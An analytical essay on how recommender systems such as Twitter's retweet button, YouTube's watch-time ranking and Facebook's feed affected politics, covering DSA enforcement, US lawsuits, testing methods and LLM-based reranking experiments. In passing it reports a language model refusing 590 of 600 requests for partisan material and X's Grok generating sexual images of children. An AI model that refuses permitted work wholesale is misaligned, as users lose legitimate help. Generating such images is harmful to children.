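Chris Wetherell led the team that built Twitter's retweet button in 2009. Later ranking systems counted the reshares it produced as a sign of quality, though the button itself is not a recommender. Before the button existed, people had to copy a tweet's text, paste it into a new tweet and add the author's name to pass it on. Twitter wanted to save them the trouble, and Wetherell hoped the button would give people from underrepresented groups a larger audience.

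Chris Wetherell, the developer who led work on Twitter's retweet button, recalled in BuzzFeed News' 2019 article *How the Retweet Ruined the Internet* that the team talked about earthquakes and other emergencies in which fast sharing would help. The question of what people were sharing came up only two or three times. According to the BBC's *Twitter's retweet inventor says idea was 'loaded weapon'*, he said no one at Twitter had anticipated how the button would change the way people used the site.

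Wetherell changed his mind in 2014, when he watched people use retweets to coordinate Gamergate, a harassment campaign against women in the games industry. The technologist Andy Baio collected 316,669 Gamergate tweets over 72 hours and found that about 69 per cent were retweets. Wetherell recalls that when he raised his worries with engineers who worked on social media, one replied, "This is not something we need to think about." By then Facebook had copied the retweet. It introduced a share button for phones eight days after the 2012 US election, when its managers were looking for ways to increase engagement. Its researchers later found that misinformation was unusually common among reshares.

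Wetherell, who invented the button, thinks it did harm because it removed a moment of thought. David Rand, who studies misinformation at MIT, told BuzzFeed News that people who stop to think are better at telling true stories from false ones. But the case against the button is weaker than Wetherell's regret suggests. Baio did not report what share of other tweets were retweets, so his figure has no baseline. Hatred spread in Myanmar even though most Facebook users there still copied posts by hand. Jason Goldman, Twitter's head of product in 2009, puts more of the blame on what he calls "the dunk mechanism", the later quote retweet feature that lets people add a comment.

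Wetherell's testimony is better evidence of how the team worked than of the button's effect on politics. He was recalling conversations from ten years earlier, but he had little to gain by saying that his team had hardly discussed the question. The team was copying something users already did, and BuzzFeed News describes such copying as standard practice in the industry at the time, done without much thought. Wetherell's colleagues could easily have taken the existing behaviour as evidence that a faster version would be harmless.

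### Warnings from 1996 to 2011

Academics were discussing the general danger before Google existed. Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson (1997), in *Electronic Communities*, asked whether the internet would bring people together or divide them into separate groups. An earlier version won a conference prize in December 1996.

Their argument begins with limited attention. A person can deal with only so many contacts, however many the internet offers. In a small town, geography forces a mixture on people, and the butcher has to talk to the baker. Online, each can spend the same hours with others in the same trade. To measure the result, they listed how much each person knew about each topic and compared the lists:

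similarity = (*P*₁ · *P*₂) / (‖*P*₁‖ × ‖*P*₂‖)

The top line multiplies the two lists topic by topic and adds up the products. The bottom line adjusts for how much each person knows in total. Suppose the baker knows two units about bread and one about meat, while the butcher knows one about bread and two about meat. Their similarity is

(2 × 1 + 1 × 2) / (√5 × √5) = 4/5 = 0.8

If the baker and the butcher both go online and spend all their attention on their own trades, the baker has three units about bread, the butcher has three about meat, and their similarity is zero. In the paper's illustration, with twelve people and three types of interest, average similarity falls from 0.77 to 0.27.

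This can happen even without strong preferences, as long as people's tastes are narrower than the mixture their neighbourhood would have given them. Filtering can make it worse, because reading about a subject may increase a person's interest in it, and the software then has a narrower taste to satisfy. Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson noted that others might do the filtering without a person's knowledge or consent, and they mentioned Firefly, a website that recommended music based on what similar users liked. They feared that people would form "virtual cliques" and reinforce their biases. But they did not think this inevitable, since in their model people who want variety become less divided when they go online.

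In *Democracy and the Internet*, the law professor Cass Sunstein (2001) described experiments in more than a dozen nations in which people who discussed an issue with like-minded people tended to end up with a more extreme version of their original view. They heard mostly arguments for one side, and they adjusted their opinions to be well regarded by the group. Sunstein was mainly concerned with people choosing their own news, although one of his examples, the TiVo television recorder, also learned its owner's tastes and suggested programmes.

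By 2011 the companies were choosing much of what users saw. In a talk that year, *Beware online "filter bubbles"*, the activist Eli Pariser said that conservatives had disappeared from his Facebook feed because the software had removed them after he clicked more often on links from liberal friends. He argued that systems built mainly around clicks would give people "information junk food", and that algorithms lacked the ethics that newspaper editors had developed. He asked Facebook and Google employees in the audience to build a sense of civic responsibility into their code. Staff at both companies therefore had a general warning before YouTube switched to watch time and well before Facebook's 2018 change.

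Pariser's complaint about clicks has held up well. YouTube abandoned views as its main measure a year later because they rewarded misleading titles, and Twitter users in 2023 did not prefer the political tweets its ranking selected. The prediction that scattered people with fringe views would find one another also looks right. Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson listed militia members alongside wine lovers and Star Trek fans, and Facebook's suggestions later helped extremist groups recruit.

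The prediction that software would seal people off from opposing views has been much less accurate. The literature review *Echo chambers, filter bubbles, and polarisation* found no support for the filter bubble hypothesis and concluded that echo chambers are much less common than people assume. On Facebook in 2020, ranking raised the share of posts from like-minded sources by only about six percentage points compared with a chronological feed.

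Researchers disagree about echo chambers partly because they measure different things. *A Systematic Review of Echo Chamber Research* (Hartmann, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared 129 studies. Those that used platform data to examine whether similar people connect often found echo chambers, while those that looked at what people were exposed to across all their media, often through surveys, tended not to. Both findings can be true of the same person, who might talk politics only with allies online and still watch the evening news. Hartmann and colleagues also suspect that journals are less willing to publish studies that find no echo chambers, which would make echo chambers look more common than they are.

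These warnings may have been less useful to engineers than they now appear. They mostly concerned isolation, and a company that checked its feed for isolation would have found plenty of opposing views in it. The later cases more often involved hostility, such as attacks on the other side and posts that drew replies because they annoyed people. The three warnings also contained little about politicians and publishers changing what they produced, although Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson foresaw that news and advertisements might be worded to get past people's filters.

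### Merton's five sources

The sociologist Robert Merton's 1936 paper *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* gave five reasons why deliberate actions have unexpected results. All five have some counterpart in the recommender cases, though they do not all explain the same thing.

Merton began with ignorance, which he accepted can be reasonable because people may not have time to find out more. The retweet team's ignorance was probably of this kind. Facebook's ignorance about Myanmar is harder to excuse, because the company kept offering a ranked feed there even though it could not count hate speech in Burmese and local groups were telling it what they saw. If a former executive's account is right, some of the ignorance at YouTube was deliberate, because lawyers advised some staff not to look for questionable videos.

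One kind of error Merton described is assuming that what worked before will work again. YouTube made this error when it switched to watch time, which worked well against clickbait, and assumed that it would also measure viewers' happiness. Facebook made a similar mistake when it treated comments as a sign of friendship.

People may also want an immediate result so much that they do not consider what else will follow. Examples include YouTube's billion-hour goal, Facebook's worry about falling comments, and Zuckerberg's reluctance in 2020 to accept much of a drop in the interaction metric in exchange for a wider fix to harmful reshares. This motive doesn't explain everything. Removing the angry reaction from Facebook's formula did not measurably reduce activity, yet managers had rejected a worldwide version of the change the year before.

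Basic values may explain that refusal better. Merton argued that people who feel bound by a principle may not ask what acting on it will lead to. The employee who explained the decision on the angry reaction said that Facebook did not want to treat some emotions differently from others. Wetherell remembers being proud that his team had "put power in the hands of people", a phrase that later alarmed him. It is difficult to tell how much of this was principle, because neutrality also protected Facebook from accusations of political bias.

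The last source is the self-defeating prediction, which fails because people act on it. Merton's example was Karl Marx's forecast of growing misery, which encouraged workers to organise and so slowed what he had predicted. Tufekci's 2018 claim about YouTube may be a recent case, because YouTube changed its recommendations in 2019 and most of the research that found little radicalisation tested the later system. Unlike the other four, this source explains why a critic might look wrong rather than why a designer missed a harm.

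Merton was writing about unanticipated consequences. Once an employee has described an effect in a memo, the company can no longer call it unanticipated, though it may still be unintended, and leaving the system unchanged becomes a decision. Ignorance and error therefore explain how the systems were designed better than why the company took years to respond to the first internal warning. Interest and values seem to explain more of that delay.

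### Accuracy as the goal

The researchers who developed recommenders had long judged them by how well they predicted ratings. The best-known example is the Netflix Prize, a contest that Netflix launched in 2006. It offered $1 million to the first team to reduce the error in its predictions of film ratings by 10 per cent, and a team won it in 2009. The contest measured error like this:

error = √(average of (predicted rating − actual rating)²)

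A system can do well on this measure and still recommend the wrong film. Suppose a viewer would give three films 5, 4 and 1 stars.

| | Film A | Film B | Film C | Error | First choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viewer's own rating | 5 | 4 | 1 | | A |
| System 1 | 4.4 | 4.5 | 1.0 | 0.45 | B |
| System 2 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.00 | A |

One system can predict ratings with less than half the error of another and still rank the second-best film first. In *Being accurate is not enough*, published in 2006, the year the Netflix Prize began, McNee, Riedl and Konstan argued that the focus on accuracy had harmed the field, because the most accurate recommendations are sometimes not the most useful. In a 2012 workshop preface, Amatriain, Castells and three colleagues wrote that error in predicting ratings was still by far the most common way to test a system offline, even though most researchers thought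 it inadequate. Three of the five worked at Netflix or LinkedIn.

This tradition probably explains why academic research offered companies few ways to detect political effects. It explains much less about what the companies did, because YouTube and Facebook based their decisions on live tests of viewing and interaction, not on errors in predicted ratings. *Being accurate is not enough* called for evaluation centred on the user, but this would not have helped much with politics either, because, like YouTube's later satisfaction surveys, it leaves out harm to anyone else.

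### What a product test leaves out

The companies' own tests had a related gap, because an A/B test cannot detect a change that affects both groups equally. Suppose the number of hostile posts a user sees rises by

*d* × *r* + *s* × *R*

where *r* is 1 for a user who has the new ranking and 0 for one who does not, and *R* is the share of all users who have it. The direct effect, *d*, comes from the way the ranking sorts existing posts. The spillover, *s*, comes from other people and publishers reacting to the ranking, and everybody experiences it.

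In an invented example, *d* is 1 extra hostile post per 100 and *s* is 10. A company tests the ranking on 1 per cent of its users:

test group = 1 + 10 × 0.01 = 1.1

control group = 10 × 0.01 = 0.1

The measured difference is 1, so the team reports one extra hostile post per 100 and launches the ranking. Once everybody has it, the increase is 1 + 10 = 11 per 100. Neither a larger sample nor keeping 1 per cent of users off the new ranking after the launch would have revealed the other 10. Those users would also see about 10 extra hostile posts per 100, so the measured difference would still be 1.

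Nobody has published a reliable figure for *s* on any of these platforms. It may often be small, but it is unlikely to be zero. On Twitter, for example, tweets that users with ranked timelines retweeted also reached the holdout group. In *Ranking for engagement*, Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio built an economic model in which people's reactions to an item determine how visible it is to others, who then react to it themselves. In the model, giving more weight to likes and reshares amplified misinformation. An experiment that treats users as independent of one another does not fully capture this feedback.

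Short tests also miss effects that build up over time. Facebook planned one of its main experiments on harmful reshares to last a month. People who followed activists because of X's ranked feed would keep seeing those activists' posts long after a one-month test ended. A company could run a longer test, but its engineers would have to wait for the result while other teams kept changing the product, whereas engagement figures were available almost immediately.

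### How publishers learn from the ranking

The most important political spillover is probably a change in what people publish. Clementson describes engagement ranking as a "selection environment". It gives some messages a larger audience, and people who post learn which messages do well. Over time, this changes the messages available to everyone, including people whose own opinions have not changed.

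A small advantage can have a large effect if publishers keep responding to it. Suppose a party's posts are half attacks and half positive messages. Each attack reaches *a* times as many people as a positive message, and each month the party shifts its mix in proportion to reach. After *n* months,

share of attacks = *a*ⁿ / (*a*ⁿ + 1)

If attacks reach 50 per cent more people (*a* = 1.5), their share rises from 50 to 80 per cent, the change one Polish party reported to Facebook, in about three and a half months. If attacks reach only 10 per cent more people, the same change takes about 14 and a half months. At that rate, the share would rise only from 50 to 52.4 per cent during a one-month test, and the test would not detect even that rise because the party's posts go to people in both of the test's groups.

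Real parties don't behave so mechanically. Some Spanish parties told Facebook that they tried to avoid harsh attacks, and an outside analysis of Polish parties only partly supported the claim that they had become more negative. Parties could also learn the same lesson without any ranking. *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low quality news*, which compared seven platforms, found that a user's posts linking to lower-quality news got more engagement on average than the same user's posts linking to better news, even where no algorithm ranked the posts. Ranking may therefore increase a reward for bad material that already existed. In the example, it might raise *a* from 1.1 to 1.5, which would make the change four times as fast.

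In 2019, Facebook's researchers asked political parties how the platform's ranking had changed what politicians posted. But interviews do not produce a number that managers can consider alongside comments and daily users when deciding whether to launch something. No company appears to have published a regular measure of this effect.

### Home markets, growth and responsibility

The companies knew most about the countries where they had the most staff and the best software. YouTube reduced borderline recommendations in the United States first and did not cover every market until 2021. Facebook's classifier for political posts missed many of them in countries at high risk of violence, and in Myanmar its software could not read the script most people used. A change that looked safe in American data could be much more dangerous in a place with fewer reviewers and fewer other sources of news.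 Hartmann and colleagues found that academic research on echo chambers also concentrates heavily on the United States, so academics were badly placed to correct the companies' picture of other countries.

Commercial incentives favoured growth. John Montgomery, who oversaw brand safety at the advertising company GroupM, told BuzzFeed News that people who see what interests them stay longer, and the site can then show them more advertisements. Reshares also give advertisers an audience they have not paid for. Wetherell thought advertisers would be less interested in a platform without a retweet button, which would be a serious problem for a company that depended on advertising. These incentives apply even if nobody wants a political effect. A team with a target for viewing hours has a reason to investigate a drop in viewing, but much less reason to investigate who is watching.

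The common complaint that nobody was responsible for political effects fits YouTube better than Facebook. At YouTube, the engineers optimised a metric that another division had chosen, and the policy staff who decided what broke the rules did not run the ranking. If promoting a permitted video caused harm, the problem could easily belong to neither group. Facebook had whole teams studying misinformation and polarisation. They found problems and designed fixes but lacked the authority to introduce them without approval from executives, who also had to protect engagement and relations with politicians.

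### The case for the designers

Hindsight makes the harms look more obvious than they were. Employees of a large company warn about many things, and journalists later look for the warnings that came true. Suppose staff raise 100 concerns in a year and five turn out to be right. Anyone who later reads only those five will wonder how managers could have ignored them, but the managers had all 100 and no way to tell which five were right. Readers cannot tell from the leaked documents how many of Facebook's internal predictions failed, because people selected the documents for their interest.

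Reasonable people also doubted the early academic warnings. In *Different Media*, a reply to Sunstein, Ronald Jacobs agreed that the internet would encourage extremism at the fringes, but he pointed out that militias and white supremacists had existed before the internet and had recruited successfully through older media and personal contacts. That remains a fair objection to blaming a recommender for the existence of an extremist movement.

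Several of the feared effects have since turned out to be small or hard to find. The Facebook experiments of 2020 detected no change in attitudes, and most research on YouTube since 2019 has found little radicalisation. Garrett (2026), in *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions*, combined surveys with records of online activity in two large American panels, one about the 2020 election and one about the pandemic. Use of Facebook, Twitter, YouTube or Instagram was not associated with a significant decline in people's ability to tell true claims from false ones. The study covers social media use as a whole, not any particular ranking, and would not detect a change in how parties campaign. But much of the later evidence supports the doubt a manager might have had in 2017 that a feed could quickly change people's beliefs.

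The systems also had benefits, such as helping people in Myanmar organise peaceful protests, and some remedies made things worse. Removing reshares left Americans knowing less about the news, and when Facebook reduced political content, reliable news organisations also lost much of their engagement. Wetherell himself does not want to abolish the retweet, because he thinks people would then pay users with large followings to spread their messages. He would prefer to suspend the button for audiences that regularly amplify abusive posts.

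Uncertainty about a warning is a better reason for not redesigning a system than for not investigating it. Suppose a warning has a 5 per cent chance of being right, and the harm it predicts would be 50 times as great as the burden of checking. If checking would prevent the harm, it is worthwhile, because the expected benefit is 2.5 times the burden (0.05 × 50 = 2.5). Managers who dismissed 100 such warnings without checking any would have made a mistake, even though they would have been right about roughly 95 of them.

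The defence that designers could not have foreseen the harms is strongest for the original designs. Nobody building a retweet button in 2009 or a watch-time formula in 2012 had good evidence of what it would do to politics, and the most confident critics were often wrong about the details. The defence is weaker for Myanmar, where people in the country gave the same specific warning for years. It is weakest for Facebook's angry reaction. By 2019 the company's own data scientists had linked it to misinformation and proposed an easy remedy, but the company took more than another year to stop counting it when ranking posts.

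## How deployed recommendation systems are tested today

For most of the period these cases cover, a company that heard a warning about its recommender could decide whether to investigate. That changed in the European Union in 2023, when the Digital Services Act began to apply to the largest platforms. Researchers have also found ways to test a feed without the company's help. Several of the earlier harms would still be hard to catch today.

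### What the Digital Services Act requires

The strictest duties apply to platforms with at least 45 million users in the EU, according to *Between Search and Platform* (2026). Five of these duties affect recommenders.

| Article | What the platform must do |
|---|---|
| 34 | Assess systemic risks every year, and before launching a feature likely to have a critical impact on them |
| 35 | Take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks |
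| 37 | Pay for an independent audit every year |
| 38 | Offer a version of each recommender that does not rely on profiling the user |
| 40 | Give data to regulators and to researchers whom regulators have approved |

The systemic risks in Article 34 include "any actual or foreseeable negative effects on civic discourse and electoral processes", which *Mapping Compliance* (2025) identifies as the most relevant phrase for elections. Platforms must consider how their recommenders' design contributes to these effects. The duty also covers lawful posts, so it could apply to a party's attack on its opponents even if the attack breaks no rule.

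The Act gives little help in deciding when a political effect counts as negative. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) attributes the lack of detailed guidance on elections to persistent disagreement among EU countries about what platforms should do about political speech. A platform whose ranking rewards harsh campaigning therefore has to judge for itself whether this is a negative effect or ordinary politics.

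Independent auditors then examine the platform's work. *Doing Audits Right?* (2025) explains that the platform must correct any deficiencies they find, document the corrections and undergo another evaluation. But auditors who mainly check whether a platform followed its own method may find little wrong, even if that method never measured what the ranking promotes.

An EU official said that only 0.2 per cent of TikTok's users choose the option in Article 38, a feed without personalisation, according to mitk.am's *ԵՄ-ն մեղադրում է TikTok-ին «ճագարի անցքեր» ստեղծող ալգորիթմ մշակելու մեջ* (2026). Wider use might not reduce the political effects much. A chronological feed is one way to comply, and on Facebook in 2020 it left people's attitudes unchanged and showed them more untrustworthy sources.

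### TikTok's assessment of its own feed

Platforms must publish their risk assessments, though they may remove confidential material. TikTok's report for 2025 reveals little about what its recommender does. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) examines how the company dealt with "concentrated content", TikTok's term for similar videos that break no rule but may harm someone who watches many of them. TikTok put this risk in one category with overuse and unhealthy comparison with other people. It rated the whole category medium-high before safeguards and medium after them, so the report doesn't show how it rated the recommender's part.

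The main safeguard is software that breaks up runs of similar videos. TikTok did not disclose how much repetition the software allows. To support the lower rating, it cited the number of videos it had removed for breaking its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. As Isola points out, the software deals with videos TikTok does not remove, so these figures cannot show whether a user still gets a fifth video on the same theme. TikTok also cited removals when it defended its conduct in the Romanian election. A useful test would measure how often one video follows another on the same theme, with the software on and off.

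TikTok disputes that its safeguards are weak. It told Reuters that it gives users "direct and intuitive control over their content experience", Cybernews reports.

### Enforcement up to late 2026

The European Commission issued its first fine under the Act on 5 December 2025, ordering X to pay €120 million. Bellissens (2026), in *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*, lists three breaches. X had misled users by selling the blue tick that once meant it had checked an account's identity, kept an inadequate public archive of advertisements, and obstructed researchers' access to data. Elon Musk called for the EU to be dissolved and portrayed the decision as censorship, according to Goodwin's *EC Issues First Non-Compliance Fine Under The DSA*.

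None of the three breaches concerned the political effects of X's ranking. The Commission came closest when it objected that paying subscribers got more visibility for their replies, and more still if they paid for a higher tier. Fabbri (2026) explains in *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* that this detail became public because a committee of the US House of Representatives released the decision, which the Commission had not published. The breach over data may matter more for testing, because outsiders who wanted to study X's feed have mostly had to recruit volunteers or run automated accounts.

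The Commission directly challenged engagement-based ranking on 6 November 2026, in its preliminary findings about TikTok's For You feed. One official told reporters this was a first for the Commission. According to mitk.am, when reporters asked about radicalisation, another official said the investigation had concentrated on mental health because the evidence there was strongest. That is reasonable for a regulator that may have to defend its decision in court, but it leaves political effects for later.

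The Commission suggested several remedies, including that TikTok test its algorithm regularly, according to the Society for Computers & Law. The suggestions came with its fifth accusation that TikTok had broken EU rules, and it had not yet fined the company. It closed the advertising part of the investigation in December 2025 after TikTok made binding commitments, according to Slaughter and May. The case about Romania's election remains open.

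Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, doubts that the Commission is enforcing the Act firmly enough. Her example is Grok, X's chatbot, which generated at least 23,000 sexual images of children for users in late 2025 and early 2026. She asks what people can expect when a harm is more contested if regulators cannot act effectively in such a clear case. Her question applies to recommendation systems because a feed's influence on politics is among the most contested harms.

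### Whether the Act would have caught the earlier harms

The Act best fits the case of Facebook's 2018 ranking change. A change that large would probably have required an assessment before launch, and some of the parties that later complained were from Poland and Spain, which are in the EU. The Commission could also have demanded Facebook's internal research without waiting for a leak. But an assessment based on the usual A/B tests would have missed how parties responded to the change. Facebook's researchers did ask parties about this, but the Act doesn't specifically require companies to do so.

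Most of YouTube's borderline videos were lawful, but the Act would still have covered their effects on elections or public health. It would have required YouTube to look for those effects, though perhaps only with a measure it chose itself. The Act would not have helped people in Myanmar, because it protects people in the EU.

Romania is the least encouraging case. The EU's Digital Services Act had applied to TikTok for more than a year when Călin Georgescu won the first round of the 2024 presidential election, and the yearly risk assessment required by the Act did not prevent the manipulation. The Act did at least let the European Commission order TikTok to preserve its data, whereas Facebook was under no comparable order from a regulator during the killings in Myanmar.

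### Liability in the United States

The United States has no equivalent of the Digital Services Act. People who think a recommender harmed them generally have to sue, and courts reject many of these lawsuits under Section 230, the immunity law that blocked the Rohingya refugees' claims against Meta. In *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023), the family of a woman killed in the 2015 Paris attacks blamed YouTube for recommending Islamic State videos. The Supreme Court declined to decide whether Section 230 covers recommendations. In a companion case, *Twitter v. Taamneh*, it held that platforms did not aid terrorists by using software that matches any kind of content with users likely to view it.

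Appeals courts have since disagreed about whether Section 230 protects recommendations. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the Third Circuit allowed a lawsuit over a ten-year-old girl who died after TikTok recommended a video of a choking challenge. The court treated the recommendation as TikTok's own expression, which Section 230 does not protect. In *M.P. v. Meta* (2025), the Fourth Circuit rejected a claim that Facebook's algorithm had helped radicalise the man who murdered nine people at a church in Charleston. The court regarded ranking posts as part of publishing them.

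Plaintiffs have done better with claims about harm to children, as in the Los Angeles verdict against YouTube and Meta. In September 2026 TikTok agreed to pay Alabama at least $100 million and restrict teenagers' use, according to Khaleej Times' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' design of For You feed* (2026). It is easier to sue over a child's compulsive use than over a more hostile election campaign, because the campaign has no single victim. Lawsuits can force companies to disclose documents, but only after somebody has been hurt, and they do not require anyone to test a feed in advance.

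### What each method can detect

Legally required assessments of recommenders are only as good as the tests available, and each of the main testing methods misses something that another can detect.

| Method | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Holdout group | Lasting differences between users with and without a feature, even fairly rare ones if the group is large | Effects that reach both groups, such as harsher posts by parties |
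| Field experiment | What a change to the feed does to the people who get it | Slow effects, rare harms and changes in what people publish |
| Browser-extension re-ranking | Effects of a ranking that the platform has not built or would not test | Use of phone apps; what would happen if everyone had the new ranking |
| Sock-puppet audit | What the system offers an account that behaves in a set way | How many people behave like that, and whether their views change |
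| Panel of browsing records | What people watch, and how far a few heavy viewers account for it | Recommendations they ignored; what they would have watched otherwise |
| User survey | Opinions, satisfaction and bad experiences that clicks do not record | Harm to other people, and anything the user does not notice |

Normally, only the platform can run a holdout group, and it can end one at any time. Twitter's holdout group proved useful in a way its creators had not planned.

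Combining methods can fill some of the gaps. The counterfactual bots, for example, combined records of what real people had watched with YouTube's recommendations. Researchers can also add surveys to an experiment to measure opinions as well as clicks. No combination yet measures the supply effect well, because researchers would have to compare whole countries or communities with different rankings rather than individual users.

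### One user in 10,000

Suppose a recommender badly affects one user in 10,000, for instance by drawing them into a violent group. A trial has 5,000 participants, and half of them get the ranking in question. The expected number of cases among them is

2,500 × 1/10,000 = 0.25

There is a 78 per cent chance that the trial will include no case at all. If the same ranking runs on a service with a billion users, the expected number is

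1,000,000,000 × 1/10,000 = 100,000

A careful trial can therefore find nothing while the service harms as many people as live in a small city.

Some people would join a violent group even without the ranking, so finding a case doesn't show that the ranking caused it. Suppose one person in 10,000 joins without the ranking and two in 10,000 join with it. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 per cent threshold, a trial would need about 235,000 people in each group. That is far larger than the experiments academics have run on their own, but modest for a platform. With two million people in each group, about the size of Twitter's holdout, the expected numbers would be 200 without the ranking and 400 with it, a difference much too large to be chance.

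To test for a harm, a platform has to be able to count it. It can record that somebody joined a group it classes as extremist, but it cannot observe a change of conviction, and it could hardly survey millions of people about their convictions. Researchers can study fewer people by concentrating on those at high risk. If one in 100 of them would be badly affected, 2,500 treated participants would include about 25 cases. But the researchers have to know in advance who is at risk and be willing to expose them to the ranking. An ethical trial would more likely remove the suspect content from the feeds of people who already see a lot of it.

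Drug regulators have the same difficulty with rare side effects, so they collect doctors' reports for years after approving a medicine. The nearest equivalent for a recommendation system is a channel for complaints that the company takes seriously. Civil society groups in Myanmar in effect provided a channel for complaints, without pay, from 2012.

### A sleep campaign that kept people awake

Fixes also change the system, so they need testing too. In the spring of 2022, one of China's largest short-video apps, with more than 400 million daily users, tried to get people to go to bed by having 28 celebrities record friendly videos reminding viewers that it was late. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the app raised these videos' scores for a randomly chosen 10 per cent of users until each had received one.

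Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, compared 100,000 of those users with 100,000 others. During the campaign week, the group with boosted feeds had 14.75 per cent more late-night use and 2.18 per cent more total use. Its late-night use was still 3.6 per cent higher eight weeks later, after the boost had ended.

The researchers think the recommender had been showing some users less celebrity content than they wanted. Because it rarely offered them such videos, it had little data to correct this. The campaign supplied the data when people watched its celebrities. The software treated this as a sign of interest and filled their feeds with related entertainment. Over the next eight weeks, games and anime gained, while the share of recommendations on current affairs fell by 1.3 per cent and on civic news by 0.9 per cent. These relative changes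 are small, but nobody would have looked for a decline in news as a side effect of a sleep campaign.

Random assignment makes it hard to doubt that the campaign increased use. The explanation is less certain, because the researchers inferred it from changes in the feeds, and the videos may also have advertised the celebrities. Only 18.5 per cent of the group received a reminder, compared with 2.3 per cent of the others, so the result implies that late-night use nearly doubled among people who saw one because of the boost. That is a surprisingly large effect for a single clip of under 30 seconds, and another team should try to reproduce it.

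A one-week A/B test would have shown the immediate rise in use if somebody had checked total use as well as how many people had watched a reminder. It would not have covered the weeks that followed. Fixes for political effects could fail in the same way. For example, if a platform promoted videos that correct a false rumour, the system might recommend more videos about the rumour to people who watched them.

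### Language models as rankers

Large language models can assess a post's content, so a platform could in principle instruct a model in plain words to demote conspiracy theories. Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems*, using YouTube recommendations reconstructed from the viewing records of 97 Americans. They gave three models summaries of ten videos a person had watched and of the 30 YouTube then suggested, and had each model reorder the suggestions.

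One prompt's only criterion was a good match with the person's history. Another added two criteria, more varied topics and viewpoints and a lower ranking for extreme or conspiratorial videos. For people with right-leaning histories, the figures below give the chance that an extreme or conspiratorial video ranked above a randomly chosen other video. A value of 0.5 means no preference, and YouTube's own order scored 0.48.

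| Prompt | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5.6 Sol | Qwen3.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the history | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Match the history, add variety, demote extreme videos | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.29 |

Two of the three models promoted extreme videos when the prompt asked only for personalisation and did not mention politics. With the longer prompt, all three demoted them. The longer prompt removed most of the first prompt's improvement in relevance, but the results still matched people's interests at least as well as YouTube's order did.

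Ghasemian and colleagues could not establish why Sol behaved differently under the same prompt. They suspect built-in safeguards, since Sol refused 590 of 600 requests for partisan material in a separate test. A company that replaces one model with another might therefore change what its users see, even if it keeps the same instructions, and would need to repeat its tests each time.

The experiment measured only the order of the lists. No real people used them, so the experiment cannot show whether anyone would have watched the demoted videos or changed their mind. Human judges agreed with the software's label for only 62 per cent of the videos it had marked as extreme or conspiratorial, so a real service using the same labels would demote many videos that are neither.

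### Ranking by approval from both sides

Other proposals change what the system maximises. A platform could rank by survey answers, but when researchers simulated this on Twitter, the feed dropped attacks on the reader's own side and kept most attacks on the other side. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) instead used a survey of each person's values to set the ranking weights. In one of its experiments, 141 people had to pick which of two feeds had been ranked by a particular value. This tests whether people can notice the difference, but doesn't test the ranking's effect on politics.

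Cross-group approval is designed to address the political problem. The system predicts how each side will respond to each post and favours posts that both would value. One simple version scores a post by the lower of the two predictions, as in this invented example.

| | Democrats who approve | Republicans who approve | Average | Lower figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on a Republican senator | 90% | 10% | 50% | 10% |
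| Report on a dangerous bridge | 45% | 45% | 45% | 45% |

Ranking by average approval puts the attack first, and ranking by the lower figure puts the bridge first.

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this idea along with four others. From September 2024 to February 2025, a browser extension changed what people saw on Facebook, X and Reddit. The final sample had 9,386 Americans, some of whom kept the platforms' usual rankings. For one group, the extension replaced political posts with ones that a language model judged valuable to both average Republicans and average Democrats. Of the other four rankings, one promoted constructive posts, one did the same while demoting insults and outrage, one added posts that defied party stereotypes, and one added news from reliable sources.

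Averaged over all five, the new rankings lowered affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other narrowed by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. This is smaller than the effect of removing most hostile posts on X for ten days, but this trial lasted six months. Ranking by cross-group approval did not have a significant effect by itself. Significant effects did come from the ranking that added news (0.044) and the one that promoted constructive posts while demoting outrage (0.042).

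The evidence is only suggestive. The researchers had preregistered ten main outcomes and found significant effects on three. If none of the rankings had any effect, ten independent tests at the 5 per cent level would produce at least one significant result 40 per cent of the time. The estimates for polarisation pointed the same way for all five rankings, which strengthens the evidence.

The changes also made people rate their experience of the platforms slightly worse (by 0.038 standard deviations), mainly those shown added news or posts that defied stereotypes. The added news did not measurably improve people's knowledge of current events. Time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit but rose by 0.32 on X, so people do not always spend less time on a platform when its feed is less divisive. The exception on X was cross-group approval, which reduced time spent.

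Stray and colleagues expect that the benefit would be larger if a platform adopted such a ranking for everyone, because politicians and publishers would adapt to it. The extension could not test that. It also worked only on desktop computers, while most people use social media on their phones. Publishers might also adapt in unwanted ways, such as by avoiding subjects on which the two sides disagree.

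Minorities could lose most from a rule that requires broad approval. In Myanmar in 2017, a Rohingya villager's post about a burned house would probably have failed a test that required approval from the Buddhist majority. The American trial compared two large parties of similar size, so it could not have detected harm to a small minority.
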